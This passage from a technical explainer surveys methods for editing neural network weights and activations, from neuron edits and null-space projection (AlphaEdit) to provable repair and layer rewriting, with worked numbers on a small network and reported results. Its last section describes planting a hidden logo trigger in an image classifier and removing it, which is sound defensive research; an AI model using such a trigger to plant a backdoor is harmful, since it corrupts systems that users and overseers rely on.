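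Oskin measured efficacy, the average rise in the word's score where the neuron fires, and collateral, the average change in the model's word probabilities where it does not. In two models with the common activation function GELU, efficacy peaked at 3.3 and 3.9, and stronger edits lowered it while collateral kept growing. Models with the activation functions sigmoid and softplus reached 6.3 to 9.3. At an efficacy of 3, collateral was 0.023 and 0.085 in the GELU models and 0.003 to 0.041 in the others.

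Oskin's explanation is that an edit aimed at one of a neuron's functions affects all of them, and competes with the other functions. A separate analysis makes it plausible that a neuron has several functions. It sorted the words that drive a neuron by which earlier parts of the network supply the signal, and typically found four groups, such as modal verbs, prepositions or pronouns.

But the editing test does not isolate this cause. The models also differed in their attention layers, and the collateral measure leaves out every position where the neuron fires, which is where damage to its other functions would appear.

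The explanation also fits outgoing weights better than incoming ones. A change to outgoing weights takes effect whenever the neuron fires, while the effect of a change to incoming weights depends on what made it fire. If a water detector and a car detector feed the neuron separately, and only the water detector is active on the target image, the gradient for the weight from the car detector is zero. The edit then lowers the neuron's response to water without changing its response to cars. In practice, upstream neurons often have several functions, so the two responses are rarely this separate.

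An engineer can also work around superposition by choosing an almost unused neuron. Oskin took the neuron with the smallest activation on ordinary text and set its weights so that it would respond to one word and promote another. The promoted word rose from rank 578 to rank 1 where the first word occurred and stayed near rank 780 elsewhere. The model's loss on other text rose by 0.25%. In a wider series, 25% of such edits put the word in the top ten where intended, did not promote it elsewhere and kept the rise in loss below 10%. Adjusting the incoming weights to keep the neuron's activation low elsewhere raised the share to 75%. By contrast, when an engineer selects by relevance, the page-61 procedure favours neurons that are already in use.

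### Why the output may move less than expected

Later layers can counteract a change in an earlier one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) switched off attention layers in a language model at run time and found that a later attention layer substantially increased its own effect, partly making up for the loss. Some feed-forward layers normally cancelled part of the switched-off layer's contribution, and they cancelled less once it was gone. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might have explained such redundancy.

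Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation in models of several families and sizes when they removed single attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. The repair was incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes overshot the original effect. They identified two mechanisms that contribute to it. A small set of neurons cancels less once the head is gone, and the final normalisation layer rescales the whole vector.

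Normalisation can make an edit to one value change the others. Suppose a layer divides each value by the vector's length and receives (3, 4), which has length 5. Its outputs are 0.6 and 0.8. If an edit raises the first value from 3 to 4, the length grows to 5.66 and both outputs become about 0.71. The first output would have reached 0.8 if the length had stayed the same, and the second falls even though its input is unchanged. The gradient of the first output predicts that it will rise to 0.73, because the gradient includes the first-order part of the rescaling. An estimate based only on the neuron's direct contribution to the output would miss the rescaling.

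These experiments temporarily removed whole components. They did not edit weights or raise single neurons' activations, so they don't show how much of an activation edit later layers would undo. If a later layer cancels a fixed share of an earlier component's output, it will cancel the same share of any increase in that output.

Oskin tested increases, also through run-time changes. Multiplying one component's activation by 2, 4 and 8 moved the output scores of the words it favours by 0.30, 0.89 and 1.77, with little effect on the words that other edited components favour. Oskin also drove twelve trained neurons by changing the signal two layers below them. About 86% of the resulting rise in the score of each neuron's favoured word passed through the neuron itself, and the rest took other routes.

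The effect of a change also depends on the layer where it is made. Oskin added a fixed vector to the residual stream, the running sum to which every transformer layer adds its output, and measured the cosine between that vector and the resulting change at the end. The cosine was 0.11 for a vector added before layer two, and between 0.33 and 0.81, depending on the vector, for one added before layer eleven. Early additions also spread more to other positions in the text. By the time an early change reaches the output, most of it consists of later layers' responses, which are harder to predict than the change itself.

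### Measuring success and damage

The simplest measure is success on the target, which is how much the edit changed what the engineer wanted to change, on the input the program used. The edit above raised n2 by 0.7625 and y by 0.6375. A study should report the change in the output as well as the neuron, because a rise in activation is no use if the prediction stays the same or gets worse.

Generalisation measures how much the intended change appears on inputs similar to the target, such as other photographs of boats or other wordings of a question. Locality measures how much behaviour stays the same on unrelated inputs. The 71% carry-over to x′ counts as good generalisation if x′ shows another boat on water, but as poor locality if it shows a duck. The dot product does not indicate which case applies, so someone has to sort the test inputs into similar and unrelated ones before the edit.

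Locality tests that count only changed answers can miss damage. Ren and colleagues found that multiple-choice accuracy can fail to reveal erosion, so they also tracked the total probability of the four answer letters. Oskin's collateral measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Retained general ability is a broader check that uses standard tests of skills the edit was not meant to affect, such as overall classification accuracy or school mathematics.

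Stronger edits are usually more successful but do more damage. A fair comparison of two methods therefore requires either adjusting them to the same success and comparing the damage, or varying the strength of both and reporting how success trades off against damage.

Comparing the edit with random edits of equal size shows whether the direction of the change mattered, but it is a weak test of success because almost any gradient step will move the activation further. A random change to N weights typically moves the activation only 1/√N as far as the gradient step does. For the six weights here, that is 0.31 instead of 0.75, and for a million weights it is about a thousandth as far. To test whether the choice of neuron mattered, a study needs to make gradient edits to randomly chosen neurons in the same layer, adjusted to raise their activations by a similar proportion.

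Variation between runs shows how much of a result depends on chance, such as the starting weights, the order of the training data or the choice of target inputs. In Oskin's test at an efficacy of 3, one GELU model had nearly four times as much collateral as the other, although both had the same design. One sigmoid model also did worse than the better GELU model, so comparing only those two would have reversed the overall finding that sigmoid models did better.

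## Ways to confine the edit

To confine an activation edit, an engineer first has to decide what must stay the same, usually by choosing protected inputs, such as photographs the network already classifies correctly, and recording the network's outputs or activations on them. In the small network, the protected input will be x′ = (1, 2). The engineer computed the unconfined edit on x = (2, 1), but it raised n2 by 0.545 on x′.

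### Penalties

An output penalty makes the edit a minimisation problem. To raise the activation, the program looks for weights w that minimise

−a(x; w) + (λ/2) · Σₚ (f(xₚ; w) − f(xₚ; w₀))²,

where a is the chosen neuron's activation on the target input, w₀ the old weights, xₚ the protected inputs and f whatever should stay the same on them. The constant λ sets the strength. The old outputs serve as targets, so this needs no correct answers, but every step costs a forward and a backward pass for each protected input. It reduces side effects without ruling any out.

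A penalty also has no effect on a single gradient step. All the differences are zero at the old weights, so the penalty's gradient is zero and it only affects the update from the second step. An engineer who adds a penalty to the page-61 edit therefore has to take several steps or solve for the whole change at once.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalises changes to important weights instead of changes to outputs:

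(λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (wᵢ − w₀ᵢ)².

The importance Fᵢ is the average squared gradient, with respect to weight i, of the log-probability that the network gives to answers on the old task. The program uses the old examples only once, to compute these values, and then stores two numbers per weight. But EWC treats each weight separately, so it also penalises pairs of changes that would cancel out.

The table shows the difference in the small network, using first-order predictions for n2. The program maximises the rise on x minus the penalty and minus ‖Δw‖²/(2η), with η = 0.05. For EWC, it uses the squared gradient of n2 on x′ in place of Fᵢ.

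| Strength λ | Output penalty: rise on x | Output penalty: rise on x′ | EWC: rise on x | EWC: rise on x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.75 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| No upper limit | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

With a very strong penalty, EWC changes only the three weights whose gradient on x′ is zero. The output penalty keeps more of the intended rise because it also allows combinations of weight changes whose effects on x′ cancel.

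### Masks and frozen neurons

A sparse mask restricts the edit to some of the weights by multiplying each entry of the gradient by 1 or 0 before the step. The mask takes one bit per weight to store and guarantees only that the excluded weights stay the same. Its effect on other inputs depends on how the engineer chooses it. In the small network, keeping the three largest gradient entries gives a predicted rise of 0.60 on x and 0.425 on x′. The carry-over is still 71%, so this mask makes the edit smaller but no more selective. Keeping the three weights with no gradient on x′ gives a predicted rise of 0.30 on x and 0 on x′.

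Ede, Baghdadlian and colleagues, including Samek and Lapuschkin, used LRP in *Explain to Not Forget* (2022) to choose which neurons to shield. The method protects old tasks while a network learns new ones by ordinary training, so it has no relevance region and doesn't target a single neuron.

After training on a task, the program runs LRP on a small random sample of that task's data, starting from the correct class, and ranks the neurons and filters by relevance. It switches off the least relevant ones until accuracy falls by a set amount, usually 2%. The task depends on the units that remain, so the program sets their learning rate to zero. It then restores the connections of the switched-off units and trains those units on the next task.

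In one test, Ede and colleagues took a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it to estimate age groups from faces. They allowed a 5% loss when choosing the units to freeze. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered ImageNet accuracy from 71.5% to 51.5%, while freezing kept it at 69.1%. Accuracy on the new task was lower with freezing, at 44.7% compared with 51.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. ImageNet took up about 73% of the units, and only 15% were still free after the second task.

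On ImageNet split into six tasks, freezing raised average accuracy by about 35% over fine-tuning. After two of ten scrambled-digit tasks, a small network had less than 10% of its units free, and its final average accuracy was slightly lower than with fine-tuning (75% against 77%). The network could still learn later tasks, which Ede and colleagues attribute to reuse of the frozen filters.

These comparisons are all with unprotected fine-tuning. Ede and colleagues did not test EWC or freeze an equal number of random units, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from LRP. The setting was also favourable, because the network received the task identity of each input and had a separate output layer for each task.

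Freezing a neuron's incoming weights also doesn't keep its activation constant, since unfrozen neurons may still feed into it and their outputs can change. For an activation edit, the method may freeze the neuron the engineer wants to change, because a neuron that is relevant on the target input is often relevant on other inputs too.

In the small network, h1 is the only hidden neuron with no relevance on x′. Freezing the others leaves only h1's two incoming weights to edit. A step of 0.05 on these weights raises n2 on x by 0.25 and changes nothing on x′. However, h1's effects on y cancel on x, so y stays at 3 and the edit no longer changes the prediction.

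### Orthogonal gradient descent

With no upper limit on its strength, the output penalty becomes a projection. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) proposes this as a way to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. For one protected input with gradient g′, the program replaces the gradient g by

g⊥ = g − (g · g′ / ‖g′‖²) · g′.

The dot product of g⊥ with g′ is zero, so, as *ORFit* (2022) points out, the step leaves the protected prediction unchanged locally.

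For n2, g · g′ is 10.5 and ‖g′‖² is 15.5625, so the program subtracts 0.675 times g′:

| Weight | Gradient on x | Gradient on x′ | Projected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| x2 to h1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| x1 to h2 | 2 | 1 | 1.325 |
| x2 to h2 | 1 | 2 | −0.349 |
| h1 to n2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h2 to n2 | 2 | 3.25 | −0.193 |

The squared length falls from 15 to 7.92, which cuts the predicted rise on x from 0.75 to about 0.40. The actual rise is 0.38, and n2 on x′ changes by only −0.0003. Restoring the predicted rise to 0.75 would require a step size of 0.095, which would make the total weight change 38% longer than without protection.

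The share of the predicted rise that remains is 1 minus the squared cosine between the two gradients. Protecting an input therefore removes very little of the edit if that input is unrelated to the target input, but may remove nearly all of the edit if the network processes the two inputs similarly.

The projection protects only the quantity whose gradient the program stored. Here that quantity is n2, so y still rises by 0.015 on x′ through n1. On x, y rises by 0.19, compared with 0.64 without protection. If the prediction matters most, it is better to both target and protect y. With the same six weights and step size, this raises y by 0.26 on x and changes it by −0.0005 on x′.

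With several protected inputs, the program subtracts one such term for each stored gradient. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives the rule as this sum. The sum is correct only if the stored gradients are at right angles to each other, so the program must first orthogonalise them with Gram–Schmidt. Skipping this step can create new side effects, because subtracting one term may put back part of another gradient.

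*Debugging using Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (2022) stresses that the stored gradients are those of the network's outputs, whereas most training uses the gradient of a loss. Protecting every class score of a classifier with 1,000 classes on 100 pictures takes 100,000 gradients, each with one entry per edited weight. Memory and computing time grow with the number of gradients times their length, and *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) calls storing them all prohibitive in deep learning. A variant of the original method reduces both by storing one gradient per example, that of the average class score, but it protects only the average.

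In a fully connected network, the program can avoid most of the computation for an edit with a few hundred protected inputs. Each layer's gradient has rank one, so the program can compute all the dot products from the stored vectors and solve one small system of equations for the amounts to subtract.

*Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proved that orthogonal gradient descent is robust to forgetting as long as the neural tangent kernel stays constant, but found that changes in the kernel matter in practice. In continual learning the old data may be gone, so the program has to rely on outdated gradients, but an engineer who still has the protected inputs can recompute the gradients after every small step.

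### Projection into a null space

A program can keep a layer's entire output the same on the protected inputs, instead of protecting one output at a time. Let K₀ be a matrix whose columns are the vectors that enter the layer on those inputs. A weight change Δ leaves the layer's output on them unchanged if ΔK₀ = 0. Replacing any Δ with ΔP meets this condition, where P is the matrix that projects onto the directions at right angles to every column of K₀. These directions form the null space of K₀ᵀ.

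For an activation edit, this means replacing each layer's gradient δuᵀ with δ(Pu)ᵀ. The protection is then exact for steps of any size, because the first edited layer's output stays the same on every protected input. The next layer therefore receives the same values as before, and so on up to the prediction.

In the small network, the vector entering the first layer is (2, 1) on x and (1, 2) on x′. The projection turns (2, 1) into (1.2, −0.6). At n2's own weights, it turns (1, 2) into (1, 0). The next table compares the actual effects of the edits, all with a step size of 0.05.

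| Edit | n2 on x | y on x | n2 on x′ | y on x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | +0.76 | +0.64 | +0.55 | +0.65 |
| Only h1's weights free | +0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask of weights with no gradient on x′ | +0.29 | +0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Orthogonal gradient descent, protecting n2 | +0.38 | +0.19 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Null-space projection | +0.23 | +0.18 | 0 | 0 |

The null-space edit raises n2 less than orthogonal gradient descent does, but it raises y by nearly as much and leaves every neuron unchanged on x′.

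### Why protection runs out

Each independent protected gradient removes one direction in which the weights can move. Suppose the engineer also protects the sum of n2 on (2, 0), where the neuron is off, to keep it off. With orthogonal gradient descent, the predicted rise on x then falls from 0.40 to 0.075, a tenth of its original size. Six independent protected gradients would leave no possible edit, because there are only six weights.

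Null-space projection reaches its limit sooner. The vectors entering either layer of the small network have two entries, so protecting two independent input vectors makes P zero and blocks every edit to that layer. In a larger network, a layer whose input vectors have d entries reaches this limit after d independent vectors are protected, however many neurons it has.

The inputs most in need of protection are those most similar to the target, so protecting them removes directions that the edit needs in order to generalise. Gradients in a trained network are not random. If the protected gradients were random, m of them would on average remove a fraction m/N of an edit to N weights, which is negligible for a few hundred inputs and a million weights.

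### AlphaEdit

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies null-space projection to language models. It extends ROME and its successor MEMIT, which writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Like ROME, AlphaEdit makes lasting weight changes but doesn't use a relevance region or target a chosen neuron.

Fang and colleagues estimated K₀ from 100,000 facts taken from Wikipedia. They computed P from the smaller square matrix K₀K₀ᵀ, which has the same null space, by keeping the eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero. With K₁ for the keys of the new facts, R for the gap between the desired and current outputs, and Kₚ for the keys of earlier edits, the weight change is

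Δ = R K₁ᵀ P (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

MEMIT's formula has K₀K₀ᵀ inside the bracket instead of P, so it protects old facts through a penalty. P doesn't depend on the new facts, so the program computes it only once.

For a single fact with key k and no earlier edits, the formula simplifies to Δ = R(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + ‖Pk‖²). The layer's output on k then moves ‖Pk‖² / (1 + ‖Pk‖²) of the way to its target. If the key lies almost entirely in protected directions, Pk is close to zero and the edit has hardly any effect. At n2's own weights, with x′ protected, ‖Pk‖² is 1, so a requested rise of 1 produces a rise of 0.5.

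The guarantee is weaker in practice than in the proof. Each key has far fewer than 100,000 entries, so the stored keys can easily span the whole space and leave no exact null space. Fang and colleagues noted that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so they treated any up to 0.01 as zero. The protection is therefore approximate even for the stored facts, and it covers other facts only as far as their keys resemble the stored ones.

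The main test made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 on the CounterFact dataset, which replaces true facts with false ones. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model finds the new answer more likely than the old one. Specificity is the share of questions about related subjects on which it still prefers the correct answer. In LLaMA3-8B, the results were:

| Method | Efficacy | Success on rephrased prompts | Specificity |
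|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit did much better than the earlier methods, but specificity still fell by more than 21 percentage points. The specificity questions concern subjects close to the edited ones, so their keys probably overlap with the edited keys in directions that the Wikipedia sample did not cover. On six tests of general ability, the model edited with AlphaEdit kept its original performance through 3,000 edits, while the other methods' scores approached zero after 2,000.

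Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the main figures at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. Efficacy on CounterFact changed as follows:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

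At 5,000 edits, all four models scored close to 50%, the result expected from guessing between the old and new answers. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have become saturated. GPT-J's recovery by 10,000 edits does not fit this explanation well, since a full space should not regain room after more edits. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or a measurement error. General ability declined more gradually, though LLaMA3-8B's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

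They also failed to reproduce the reported quality of generated text. The edited models produced incoherent text, and it is unclear whether the edits or the published code caused this. Comparing only the probabilities of two answers would not have revealed the problem.

The results also depended on the model. In Qwen2.5-3B, efficacy reached 99.8% and specificity fell only from 84% to 80%. In Phi-3 and Gemma-2, efficacy stayed below 50%. Gemma-2 normalises the output of each feed-forward block, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this rescales the change and violates the method's assumptions. That could explain why the edits failed to store the new facts, but it explains the loss of old facts less well, because a block's output on a stored fact, if unchanged by the edit, is still unchanged after normalisation.

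### Limits on the range of activation

A neuron with several functions may have different typical activations for each. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to confine an intervention. Its method changes activations at run time without changing the weights, and selects neurons by activation size instead of relevance.

For each neuron and concept, such as sports news, the program computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the neuron's activation on examples of that concept. The concept's range is

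[μ − τσ, μ + τσ],

with τ = 2.5, which covers almost 99% of a normal distribution. The program sets the activation to zero only when it falls in this range. This takes labelled examples of each concept and two stored numbers per neuron and concept, plus a check whenever the network runs. It guarantees that activations outside the range are unchanged, but not that the range contains only the intended concept.

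Haider and colleagues tried to erase one concept at a time from the second-to-last layer of several language models, acting on 50% of the layer's neurons in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on the erased concept and on the other concepts in the same dataset. AG-News has four news topics, and DBPedia-14 has 14 kinds of article.

| Model and dataset | Erased concept, whole neurons | Erased concept, ranges | Other concepts, whole neurons | Other concepts, ranges |
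|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Using ranges erased the concept about as well as switching off whole neurons and did less damage to the other concepts, though the damage in Llama was still severe. GPT-2 on AG-News was an exception, as the model's confidence in the other concepts fell more with ranges. Ranges also preserved general ability better. For DBPedia-14, Llama's perplexity rose from 7.0 to 7.9 with ranges, compared with 12.2 with whole neurons switched off.

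An activation edit can't reproduce this directly, because a changed weight acts at every level of activation. In the small network, n2 is 1 on x and 3.25 on x′. A run-time rule that adds 0.75 whenever n2 lies between 0.5 and 1.5 would leave x′ unchanged. It would also make the network discontinuous, since an activation of 1.49 would become 2.24 while one of 1.51 stayed the same. Building the rule into the weights would require adding neurons that test for the range. It is simpler to sort inputs by the chosen neuron's activation and use projection to protect those outside the range.

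### Edits with guarantees

When approximate protection is not enough, a program can solve for weights that provably meet a list of conditions. Sotoudeh and Thakur introduced this approach, called provable repair, in 2021. Solving for the weights of a ReLU network is hard because the output contains products of weights from different layers and each neuron can switch on or off as the weights change.

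*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) describes and extends APRNN, a later method that removes both difficulties. APRNN varies the weights of only one layer, along with the biases, so no two unknown weights multiply each other. It also requires every ReLU neuron affected by the edit to stay on or off as before on each listed input, a requirement that can be written as linear inequalities. Finding the smallest weight change is then a linear program, which solvers handle efficiently.

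For n2's own weights, call the weight from h1 p and the weight from h2 q. An engineer might require n2 to reach at least 2 on x, stay at 3.25 on x′ and remain off on (2, 0):

p + 2q ≥ 2, 3.25q = 3.25, 2p + 0.5q ≤ 0.

The second condition sets q to 1, so the first requires p ≥ 0 and the third requires p ≤ −0.25. The solver therefore reports that no solution exists, whereas a penalty would have produced weights that violate at least one condition. If the engineer lets n2 rise by up to 0.5 on x′, the weights p = −0.308 and q = 1.154 satisfy all the conditions.

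Tao and Thakur's own method, ProGrad, applies the idea to the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which many attribution maps depend on. It therefore edits a network so that its map meets set conditions, instead of using the map to choose a neuron. In the small network near (2, 1), y equals 1.5 times h2, so the gradient is 1.5 times h2's two incoming weights. A condition such as "the gradient for x1 must be at least 1" is linear in those weights. If the weight from h2 to n2 could change as well, the gradient would contain a product of unknowns, and a linear program could no longer handle the condition.

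Fixing which neurons are on makes the problem solvable but narrows the search. Any solution satisfies the original conditions, but the solver may miss a smaller edit, or find no edit when one exists, because that edit would have to turn a neuron on or off.

Tao and Thakur tested the method on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and ResNet152, using pictures that the networks misclassified after noise was added. The edit had to restore the Grad-CAM map of the clean picture. Grad-CAM weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients to show which parts of a picture influenced the network's classification. Tao and Thakur also edited two language models so that their integrated gradients on sentences about films would match those of larger models.

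| Network and inputs | Conditions met before | Conditions met after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152, 100 images | 7% | 100% | 78.3% | 78.1% | 22 min |
| ResNet152, 1,000 images | 31% | 100% | 78.3% | 77.4% | 3 h 51 min |
| ResNet50, 1,000 images | 31% | 100% | 76.1% | 74.3% | 3 h 37 min |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 200 sentences | 38% | 100% | 60.6% | 59.6% | 10 min |
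| Qwen3-1.7B, 200 sentences | 36% | 100% | 85.9% | 88.1% | 32 min |

The tests with 1,000 images and 200 sentences allowed larger deviations from the required map, so the unedited networks met more of the conditions. On ResNet152 with 100 images, networks fine-tuned with three methods designed to preserve such maps met less than 7% of the conditions, slightly fewer than the unedited network. Solving these problems required a server with 1.5 terabytes of memory, although the size of the linear program depends only on the edited layers.

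The guarantee covers only the listed inputs. It does not constrain the map for a new photograph, or for a listed one with slightly different noise, and the figures in the accuracy column are measured, not proven. APRNN can enforce output conditions over whole regions of inputs, but ProGrad cannot yet do this for gradients. A condition on the map also does not determine the predicted class, so the map could highlight the right part of a picture while the network still gives the wrong answer.

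The output version could be used to edit an activation by treating the chosen neuron as the output, requiring a target activation on x, and limiting the neuron's activation on the protected inputs. ProGrad could in principle also constrain an LRP-0 map, because in a ReLU network without biases that map equals the input times the gradient. Tao and Thakur tested neither use.

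## Experiments on image and other classifiers

The procedure on page 61 combines a relevance region, a chosen neuron and a gradient step on that neuron's upstream weights. The closest experiments on vision networks replace at least one of these parts, usually by having a person mark the region or by editing a whole layer. Most of them also provide an example of what the activations should have been, which the patent passage does not.

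### Rewriting one layer from a marked region

*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes edits to networks that generate pictures. The method starts from a region and changes one selected layer's weights by gradient steps. However, a person marks the region by hand, and the edit sets the layer's whole output there instead of one neuron's activation.

In a generator of church pictures, for example, a user copies a spire from one picture, pastes it over a dome in another, and marks a few more domes to show how broadly the change should apply. The layer's activations for the copied spire become the target output. The program takes gradient steps towards this target and regularly projects the weight change back to rank one, using the same kind of direction that ROME later used. One edit takes about eight seconds on a single graphics processor.

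Bau and colleagues measured the effect on 10,000 generated pictures. In the table, "change elsewhere" is a standard measure of how different two pictures look, computed outside the domes.

| Method | Dome area turned into spires | Change elsewhere | Dome area turned into trees | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, rank-one change | 92% | 0.02 | 49% | 0.03 |
| One layer, any change | 81% | 0.29 | 41% | 0.45 |
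| Fine-tuning all weights | 41% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.31 |

The rank-one restriction improved the intended change and greatly reduced the damage, but on a face generator it made the intended change smaller. The share of smiling faces rose from 78% to 84% with the restriction and to 91% without it, though the unrestricted edit also changed the rest of the face far more (0.30 compared with 0.04).

The study also tested neurons selected by region. The church generator sometimes produced watermark text, which Bau and colleagues marked in ten pictures. They found the channels whose activity best matched the marked areas and set them to zero. In 1,000 pictures, the unedited generator produced 64 visible watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Zeroing 30 channels removed all the middle ones and left 6 at the bottom. Zeroing 60 left 4 and began to distort the churches. A rank-one edit removed every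 watermark with little other change, although its target came from a picture that the 30-channel method had cleaned. In this test, editing a direction across many neurons worked more cleanly than zeroing a set of individual neurons. Zeroing is cruder than a gradient step, so the test doesn't show how well partly reducing the same channels would have worked.

### From generators to classifiers

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) applied the method to classifiers in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*. A person or a segmentation program again marks a region, and optimisation finds a rank-one change to the weights of one selected layer. The method doesn't use a relevance map or target a chosen neuron.

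VGG-16 often misclassified vehicles on snowy roads. To correct this, Santurkar and colleagues took a photograph of a police van and replaced the road with snow. They then edited one layer so that its output for the snow matched its output for the original road. The edit used no class labels. On real photographs of vehicles in snow, errors fell across several classes, although the edit had used only the one picture of a van. Fine-tuning on the same picture didn't reduce these errors, whether it changed one layer or that layer and all later ones.

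Such an edit could reduce accuracy on classes for which snow is useful evidence, such as "ski". On the 246 pictures with snow in the standard test set, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer correct. This loss is small, but it is measured over all snow pictures together and could hide a larger loss in a single class. Santurkar and colleagues warn that the edit would be inappropriate if recognising some class depended on snow.

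They also fixed a weakness in CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by comparing them with text. A sheet of paper with the word "iPod" on it made CLIP classify household objects as iPods. One edit, which made a layer treat the word as a blank area, corrected all of these errors. Fine-tuning could correct many of them with the right settings, but it also did damage, such as making the model associate the word "iPod" with the class in the training picture.

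For a larger test, a program found objects or surfaces in two photograph collections and changed their texture, for instance turning ordinary wheels into wooden ones. Each edit used examples from one class. With only three examples, editing often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the class that supplied the examples but usually caused more errors than it fixed in the others.

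Santurkar and colleagues got better results when they required the layer's output to match over the entire picture than when they restricted the edit to the marked region. They suggest that the rest of the picture acts as a constraint that helps preserve what the layer should keep doing. A page-61 edit could similarly protect the target image's low-relevance areas.

The method needed more data than the small number of examples suggests. Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer and other settings by testing them on separate altered pictures, including pictures from other classes, and excluded settings that lowered overall accuracy by more than 0.25%. The snow and iPod tests used settings from this larger study.

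*AI-Lancet* (2021) is closer to the patent passage in what it edits. It locates the neurons that induce an error, then alters or fine-tunes them. Like the patent passage, it selects neurons and, in the fine-tuning version, takes gradient steps on weights, but it starts from an error instead of a relevance region.

### Attribution that selects the layer

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used attribution to choose where to edit, as the patent's inventors intended, and then changed the weights there by gradient steps. Their method selects a layer instead of a neuron, uses integrated gradients instead of LRP, and does not mark a region. It needs two pictures, one with a misleading feature and a copy with that feature removed.

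Call the corrupted picture x̃ and the clean one x. With x̃ as the baseline, neuron i in layer l has the attribution

Mᵢ = (aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x̃)) · ∫ (∂f/∂aᵢ) dt,

where aᵢ is the neuron's activation, f the prediction and t the position on the path from x̃ to x. Every layer's attributions add up to about the same change in the output, so their total can't identify the layer to edit. The totals are only approximately equal in general, because this formula uses the average gradient over the whole path even for a neuron that switches on partway.

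To compare layers, Yang and colleagues combine the attributions with the direction in which a rank-one edit would change the weights:

score = ‖M · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ‖.

k* and C have the same roles as in ROME, with k* taken from the corrupted picture, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For a single position, the score is the length of M times the length of C⁻¹k*. In the small network, with (2, 0) as the corrupted input and (2, 1) as the clean one, the attributions found earlier for that baseline are −0.6 and 1.35 in the first layer and −0.25 and 1 in the second. With C set to the identity matrix, the first layer scores about 1.48 × 2 = 2.95 and the second about 1.03 × 2.06 = 2.13. The program would edit the first layer, where the neurons' attributions are larger but partly cancel.

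The program then adjusts the selected layer to make the corrupted picture produce the output that the clean one produced before the edit. After a set number of steps, it measures the network's overall accuracy and the remaining difference between the two predictions. If the loss of accuracy is still acceptable, it keeps the edit, scores the layers again and continues, possibly in another layer. Otherwise it stops.

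### Removing a hidden trigger

The main test used networks with a planted fault called a neural Trojan. Yang and colleagues added a faint logo to a few training pictures and gave them a false label, so the trained network assigned nearly any picture with the logo to that class. The attack success rate is the share of pictures with the logo that the network assigns to the false class. The network was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

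| Method | Cleaned pictures | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited network | none | 93.67% | 99.94% | 69.05% | 87.24% |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.83% | 73.07% | 65.95% | 79.91% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58% | 13.22% | 68.42% | 21.86% |
| Edit of the final layer | 1 | 92.93% | 2.57% | 67.87% | 3.01% |
| Edit of selected layers | 1 | 93.65% | 1.34% | 66.77% | 1.61% |
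| Edit of selected layers | 20 | 93.61% | 0.26% | 68.84% | 0.12% |

With one cleaned picture, the edits removed almost all of the fault, while fine-tuning left most of it. Fine-tuning changed the same final convolutional layer as the fixed edit, so the choice of layer can't explain the difference between those two. The difference comes from how the edit changes the weights, either because it is restricted to rank one or because it matches activations instead of labels.

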